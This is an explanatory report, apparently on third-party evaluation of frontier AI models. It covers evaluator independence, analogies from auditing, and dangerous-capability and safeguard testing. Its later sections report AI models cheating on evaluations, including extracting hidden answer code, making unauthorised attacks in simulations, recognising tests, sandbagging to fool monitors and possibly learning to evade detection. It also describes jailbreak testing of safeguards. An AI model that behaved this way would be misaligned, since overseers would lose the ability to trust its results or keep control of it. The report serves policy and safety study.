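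METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it discloses that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with them. It also discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations in-house. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them.

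An evaluator can avoid these ties by working without the developer's help. A commenter from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, wrote under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence. However, an evaluator without such relationships learns less about the models. Hatheway notes that developers often deny these groups full access to models and training data.

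Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks over embedded evaluators said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, weeks after publicly promising evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic disputed that description, saying that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information.

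OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

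These terms are better than a plain right of approval, but they fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make employees with concerns hesitate to get in touch.

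### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three consecutive years, and the state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for audits that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

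*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed these incentives. The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least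 accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Audits under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in chimney gas, while the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

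The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms volunteering for it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, mostly because waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is because plants responded to honest reports when they expected a penalty, and the regulator was far more likely to penalize extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

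Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. They caution that collusion between auditors and the engineers checking them may take more than two years to appear.

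### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same firm could report differently depending on who chose and paid it, and this probably applies to AI evaluators too. The effect on the dirtiest plants is also relevant because those plants risked losing their electricity. If the law provides only a modest fine, a developer has much less reason to act when an evaluator finds a serious danger.

Pollution is easier to re-check than AI risk, though. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A government laboratory could repeat a hacking test if the developer had kept an unchanged copy of the model, but it couldn't check a verifier's judgement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk in the same way, because no instrument gives the right answer. Random assignment also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment,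 but only two or three groups may be qualified to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

AI evaluators also start from a better position than Gujarat's auditors did. SecureBio and METR publish under their own names and need readers to believe them, so invented results seem unlikely. The pressure instead appears in short testing periods and redactions. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with few firms, but say American experience shows it isn't enough without a regulator watching. They also suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client, which would suit embedded evaluators.

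### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies check many medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer picks and pays the notified body. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, did this work for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland reviewed documents and quality procedures on visits it announced in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010 after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

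PIP could deceive its inspectors even if none of them were corrupt, because they relied on records the company had prepared, at times it knew about. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of trouble. European rules now require unannounced inspections at least once every five years, with tests on samples. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the TÜV organisations, which grew out of boiler inspection in the 1860s, as a model for AI testing. The PIP case is a good reason for any AI testing body based on that model to make surprise checks. An AI auditor who reads a developer's test records without running any tests could miss a deception in the same way.

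The Boeing 737 MAX failed under a closer form of delegation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees and decides on their promotions. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA delegated to Boeing much of the assessment of MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor, and key FAA officials didn't learn about the change. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In 2020 Congress tightened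 the FAA's control over the company employees it authorises to do certification work.

AI models also change during development. An evaluator who tests an early version in January and never hears about further training in February is in much the same position as those FAA officials. Evaluators therefore need the right to know about changes, as well as access to the version they were asked to test.

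### Choosing and paying the tester

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The pool wouldn't be expensive. If a tester's time costs an assumed $10,000 a week, the 2,560 tester-weeks needed to fully test 40 models a year would cost $25.6 million, or $3.2 million for each of eight developers.

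A pool wouldn't stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator if they could still choose who gets the money. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both let developers hire their own assessors, although the federal bill limits the choice to licensed verifiers. The proposal closest to Gujarat's is in California's November recommendations, under which the state would consider assigning auditors itself. The American AI Security Act avoids the commercial conflict by having the NSA do the reviews, but an intelligence agency might have its own interest in a model that is good at hacking.

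Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms, in both directions. This would stop an evaluator from writing a lenient report and joining the company a month later. It would also shrink the small pool of qualified evaluators. NPR quotes Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, as saying that people with the necessary expertise will probably have worked alongside those they assess. A one-year wait for staff who worked on a particular company's assessment would be more practical than a ban on hiring anyone from the industry. California could include such a wait when it writes its criteria for recognising verification organisations under SB 813.

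### Publication, protection and re-testing

The letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September 2026 focuses on the terms of evaluators' work. Its signatories, who include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, urge companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control over their reports, disclose their conflicts of interest and take steps to reduce them. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having, but as METR's case shows, readers can learn that an evaluator has friends at a company without being able to tell whether this changed the report.

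A legal right to report directly to government would do more to keep testers independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, testers would report to both the government and the developer, so a developer could not bury a bad result. Illinois, by contrast, will see only the developer's redacted copy of the report.

Evaluators may also need protection when a developer dislikes what they find. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the main obstacles to auditing. An earlier open letter, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to give legal and technical protection to researchers who test their models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues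 would limit that protection to auditors who follow good practice, so that careless ones don't escape responsibility.

The FRONTIER Act's shield against most victims' lawsuits could persuade more firms to enter the market, but it also removes a reason to be careful. Lawsuits are slow in any case. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the PIP breast implant scandal broke.

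That leaves re-testing by government as the main check on a verifier's honesty. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from each client and has a 50% chance of losing a client if it writes a harsh report. A harsh report then costs it $1 million on average. Suppose also that the government repeats a fifth of the verifier's tests, always spots a false report and withdraws the licence when it finds one. A lenient report would then cost a verifier with five clients $2 million on average (20% of $10 million), so it would earn more by being honest. A verifier with one client would lose only $400,000 on average, so it would earn more by being lenient.

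Developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This would protect trade secrets, but if the rule covered whole organisations, each would have only one client and little to lose.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tester | Developer hires a licensed verifier | No duty to hire one |
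| Independence | Condition of the licence | Standards for recognised organisations and registered auditors |
| Reporting | Verifier reports to government and developer together | Auditors keep reports for at least ten years |
| Check on the tester | Government can order an extra assessment | State can suspend recognition; public can report misconduct |
| Lawsuits | Verifiers mostly shielded | Courts can weigh an audit as evidence |

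The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments come closest to Gujarat's re-checks, but the under secretary would decide when to order them. Re-checking a random sample of reports each year would be better, because verifiers couldn't predict which reports the government would check, and officials wouldn't have to accuse anyone to start a check.

### How much confidence an audit gives

An independent auditor may still see too little to reach a firm conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including internal use, security and how managers make safety decisions. At the fourth, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

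Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which requires more confidential access and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI seems to fall between levels 1 and 2, since Apollo gets unreleased models and training data but often needs OpenAI to confirm what employees say. No current audit could rule out deliberate concealment like PIP's.

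They also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, which would deal with the problem the FAA had with MCAS. They propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. It could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from the plan.

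The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes eight factors that its staff consider necessary for effective assessment. They address conflicts of interest, but they also want assessors with a wide range of expertise, from cybersecurity to mental health, and audits that examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. They warn that an assessment can be too narrow to matter. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the audits cover so little that they appear not to have changed employers' behaviour much.

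## What the safety tests can show

Even an honest evaluator with a fair contract can reach the wrong answer, because AI tests are hard to design and easy to misread. The most important tests for a release law are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a pathogen. The results depend on how testers set up the task, how much of the model they can see and how long they have, so a law that requires testing has to settle these details.

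### One test from start to finish

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had held back. The worry was that criminals might use such a model to attack company networks with little human help. AISI first gave the model short hacking puzzles that required exploiting a flaw to find a hidden string of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, while no model could solve any of them before April 2025. But a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence on several machines, and a model that is good at single steps may fail to complete the whole attack.

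AISI built a practice network of about 20 computers called The Last Ones. The model being tested starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. That takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes software that let the model run a command, read the result and choose the next command, using standard hacking tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The software also condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model could keep working through a long attack.

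Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded from the score that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It couldn't conclude this about well-defended networks, because the practice network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second practice network, which imitates an industrial plant, but this showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment because the model got stuck on the plant's ordinary office computers.

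*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of the same model about a month later, and that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. With only ten attempts at each, the results are consistent with true success rates anywhere from about 26% to 88% on The Last Ones and 7% to 65% on the industrial network, so some of the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The industrial network result is clearer evidence that a model can change a good deal between a test and its release.

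### Why a low score can mislead

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to publish the model's weights. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reports that the most capable models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that could take over the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

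If Kimi K3's true success rate on an attack is 10%, testers who made ten attempts would see no successes about 35% of the time, and would then report that the model couldn't complete the attack. They would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who could retry 20 times without getting caught would have about an 88% chance of succeeding.

The token limit matters just as much. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also estimated how long a hacking task, in hours of human work, the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. If scores are still rising when a test ends, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. But on a set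 of health questions, every model stopped improving within its normal budget.

Better software around the model can also raise its score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that two weeks of work on this software added nearly 10 percentage points to one model's success rate at hacking tasks. The improved version matched the basic one's performance with about 13% as many tokens. Criminals can make improvements like these after a release, so testers have to try them beforehand. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of Europe's Code, requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.

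Tests can also become too easy. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could handle was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and the newest models began to exceed the limits of AISI's hacking tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a legislature had written a particular test into law in 2025, it would probably have needed to replace the test by mid-2026.

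### Testing the safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, and safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past them. In a safeguard test, the testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or disguising requests that gets the model to answer what it should refuse. By December 2025, AISI had tested safeguards with the leading companies, and in every system it tried, it had found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request.

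Every system would have failed a test that required unbreakable safeguards, so the effort an attacker needs is more informative. AISI describes two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on the second, where the expert had to invent a new method. A novice would presumably need far longer. But the same model can be much easier to break on requests outside biology, so testers have to try each danger separately.

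More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more. Those defences offer little protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then remove them.

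### Testing a model's own conduct

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In conduct tests, evaluators give a model a task and watch whether it breaks the rules, hides what it did or resists correction. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Misconduct can also spoil a capability test, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5 had reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR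 (2026) gives three results, depending on how it treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a reasonable judgement, and it shows that an evaluator's conclusion can rest mostly on evidence from outside its own test.

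Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it in some of its hacking tests. AISI used another AI model to search the records for rule-breaking and also reviewed transcripts by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### When a model recognises a test

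BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test system had worked out AISI's name and who was operating it, even though AISI had tried to hide clues to both.

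A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would with real users. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Models can sandbag when researchers instruct them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. As of December 2025, AISI had found no model sandbagging unprompted during its tests.

The evidence on sandbagging is reassuring but limited, because the most skilful sandbagging would be the hardest to find. AISI trained detectors on a model's internal activity. The detectors worked well on small models but were less accurate when a larger model used outside tools for a complicated task, partly because accidental and deliberate mistakes look alike.

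METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious, since OpenAI had noticed it and told METR about incidents inside the company. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. A rule that simply rewarded clean results on conduct tests could increase this risk if developers trained their models until the tests found nothing. Testers can reduce the risk by making tests look more like ordinary work and keeping some of them secret from developers.

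### What testers need to see

With query-only access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer would. This suits safeguard tests, because customers face the same defences. It works badly for capability tests, because a failed task may mean that the model can't do it, that it refused or that a filter blocked the answer. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found both refusals and faults in the models' tools, which scores alone would not have shown.

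Developers can solve part of this by giving testers a version with the safeguards removed. CAISI and AISI tested the American models in the July comparison with system-level safeguards switched off. This made little difference with Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, though developers usually show customers only a summary or nothing. The full reasoning trace can also reveal that a model planned to cheat or suspected it was being tested. But the models in AISI's study often cheated without writing anything about it, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the step in which it cheated. AISI couldn't check this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

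Internal documents can show things that no test of a finished model can, such as whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning traces, which might teach it to hide its intentions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models with full reasoning traces, along with confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR argues that ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether a model is learning to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems.

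This access comes with confidentiality restrictions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Signatories to Europe's Code commit to giving evaluators "adequate" access, which includes, where appropriate, reasoning traces, the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model without permission, so they can't easily train the next model on the evaluators' questions. But "adequate" is vague, and a statute could instead tie access to what a developer claims about its model. A developer who says that its model can't help with a cyberattack would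 have to provide a version without safeguards, and one who says that its model doesn't deceive users would have to hand over the reasoning traces.

### How long testers get

Developers have mostly given outside testers between a few days and three weeks, according to the periods that developers and testers have made public, which the blogger miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Many developers don't disclose their test periods, so the list may not be typical.

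| Model | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

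Apollo Research also had access to Claude Opus 4.6, but decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A short deadline can therefore leave a tester with no finding, which a reader might mistake for a passed test.

Europe's Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design or adapt a test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. It gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum. None of the periods in the table reaches 20 business days, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

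President Trump's June order and the American AI Security Act both set a review period of 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days. That would give testers roughly as much time as the Code's example, provided they have the right version of the model and working tools on the first day. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order doesn't define when the 30 days start. If the period began when a company announced a model, and testers received the version without safeguards ten days later, they would lose a third of their time.

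A longer testing window isn't always better, because delay is the main drawback of testing. Testers can prepare before the window opens if the developer sends them an early version, and they can reuse tests from previous models. But they can't check transcripts for cheating until a test is over, and AISI expects pressure for speed to make these checks harder. A fair deadline would run from the day the testers receive everything they need, and would restart for the affected tests if the developer changed the model substantially.

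### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a model *n* requests designed to produce a dangerous answer and it never gives one. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A failure rate above this bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

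| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails once in 2,000 requests. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

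The uses in the last column also have to resemble the requests in the test. If every test request came from someone trying to make a weapon, the bound applies only to people like that. If one real request in 10,000 were of that kind, 100 million uses would include 10,000 of them, and a failure rate of at most 0.1% would mean up to ten dangerous answers. But 30 requests reworded 100 times each provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate ones, and real attackers adapt when an approach fails. The calculation is therefore more reliable for frequent, ordinary failures than for attacks by a determined criminal.

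Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each request came to getting a harmful answer. A model's answers vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

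As an invented example, suppose the most effective of 100 hostile requests succeeds once in a million tries (10^−6), and the most effective of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10^−4). Making the set ten times larger reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent's size will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 requests would then succeed about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 requests, each sent once, would probably have found no successes.

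Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested whether a small set of requests can be used to forecast the risk from a much larger one. They used requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances on two Claude models and their earlier, less trained versions. In one comparison they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, forecasts for the single most effective request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

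A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but it is much better than a clean score that misses the risk completely. The method also fits its curve to only the ten riskiest requests, so an unlucky sample can distort the forecast, and it assumes that real requests will resemble the test set. The tests reached 90,000 requests, whereas popular models answer billions a day, so a forecast for a full release would extend the curve far beyond the tested range. The rest of the evidence on rare failures has to come from monitoring a model in use.

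### What would count as a pass

Illinois and California can avoid defining a passing test result because their laws don't let officials stop a release. A law that requires approval has to say what result is good enough, and there are three main ways to do that.

A fixed score is the easiest rule to understand. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that completed The Last Ones more than twice in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which completed it three times, would have failed. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would score two or fewer about 38% of the time, so a developer that could repeat the test might pass by luck. Every model would have passed with a budget of 20 million tokens. The law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the token budget, the software around the model and the treatment of cheating, and officials would have to update all of them as models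 improved. Still, a court could check whether the agency had followed the rule, and every developer would face the same one.

The second option is to compare a model with what people can already use. If a new model gives criminals no more help than one they can download for free, blocking it achieves little. Comparison also suits biology, where testers can measure how much a model helps people. AISI reports that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who used only the internet. At that ratio, if 10% of the internet group succeeded, about 34% of the group with AI would.

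How much risk a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. The same model might look dangerous compared with an internet search and harmless compared with last year's models. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. As open models improve, a new model with today's most worrying abilities could pass within a year because those abilities would already be publicly available. That may fairly describe the added risk, but it means the standard gets looser every time someone publishes a dangerous model.

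Europe's Code exempts a model from the full process if it is as safe as a reference model. This could let risk build up over a long series of small improvements, but the Code limits this by barring developers from using an exempt model as the reference for another. If a reference model turns out not to be safe after all, the developer has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full process.

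The third option is a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and in 2024 AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer would list the ways an attacker could use the model, choose a test for each, and explain why the model's failure on the test means that the attack would fail in reality. The developer of Mythos Preview couldn't make this argument, at least for weakly defended networks, and would have to argue instead that safeguards, monitoring or limits on who can use the model reduce the danger enough.

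A written safety argument fits the evidence better than a single score, because it has to connect the tests to the way people will use the model. It also exposes weak claims. A developer that promised fewer than one dangerous answer in 100 million uses couldn't support that with 3,000 clean trials alone, and would have to show what else would catch the failures. But the developer writes the argument, and a regulator short of experts might accept any long, confidently written document. Officials would also have to explain their decisions well enough for a court to review them.

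For severe harms, the best legal standard would probably combine a test score with a safety case. Models that reached a low threshold score on a test with a fixed number of attempts and a generous token budget could be required to have a full safety case. For example, a threshold of one success in 30 attempts at The Last Ones would catch a model with a 10% success rate about 96% of the time. A model that reached the threshold could still go on sale if its developer made a convincing case for the safeguards, so an over-cautious threshold would mean more time and paperwork for the developer but wouldn't ban a useful product.

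## Ethical, social and environmental benchmarks as conditions of approval

Almost everyone wants tests to detect models that can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen. Some people also want regulators to require evidence, before a model goes on sale, that it treats people fairly, doesn't harm workers or communities, and doesn't use too much energy or water. None of the main American or European laws and bills on frontier models sets a minimum score for release on any of these additional grounds. China does set minimum scores, which mostly concern what a model may say.

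### Who has proposed it

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, makes the best-known case for borrowing from drug regulation. The institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argues that rich firms treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company can't sell anything until the regulator agrees. Requiring approval gives companies a reason to obey the law and to study their products. The institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them.

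The FDA also asks whether a drug works. The AI Now Institute thinks this question could be a powerful starting point for regulating AI, because any AI system may do some harm and a regulator has to decide whether the benefits outweigh it. That standard is broad enough to include unfair treatment or lost jobs, but testers would still need measurable criteria. By July 2024 the institute thought approval before release was a distant prospect in the United States, and it drew lessons from the FDA rather than treating it as a model to copy.

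The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued in his 2023 article "Sustainable AI Regulation" that publishing emissions figures isn't enough. He proposed sustainability requirements for the design of AI systems, restrictions on training data, and caps on consumption, possibly through the EU's emissions trading scheme. Such a cap would limit companies' total consumption rather than set a test that each model has to pass.

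The closest American bill is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Approval would have to ensure that products are "safe and effective", the FDA's phrase, and don't threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity. The bill leaves the method of measuring this to those later laws. Its environmental conditions apply to data centres, not models. A new data centre could not worsen climate change or raise consumers' electricity bills, and affected communities could reject it.

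Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, months before Democrats won both chambers, an Associated Press story published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to advance in either.

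The bills with more support are much narrower. The FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. A model that consistently rejected qualified job applicants because of their age would not pose a catastrophic risk under that definition, however many people it affected.

### Scoring a bias test

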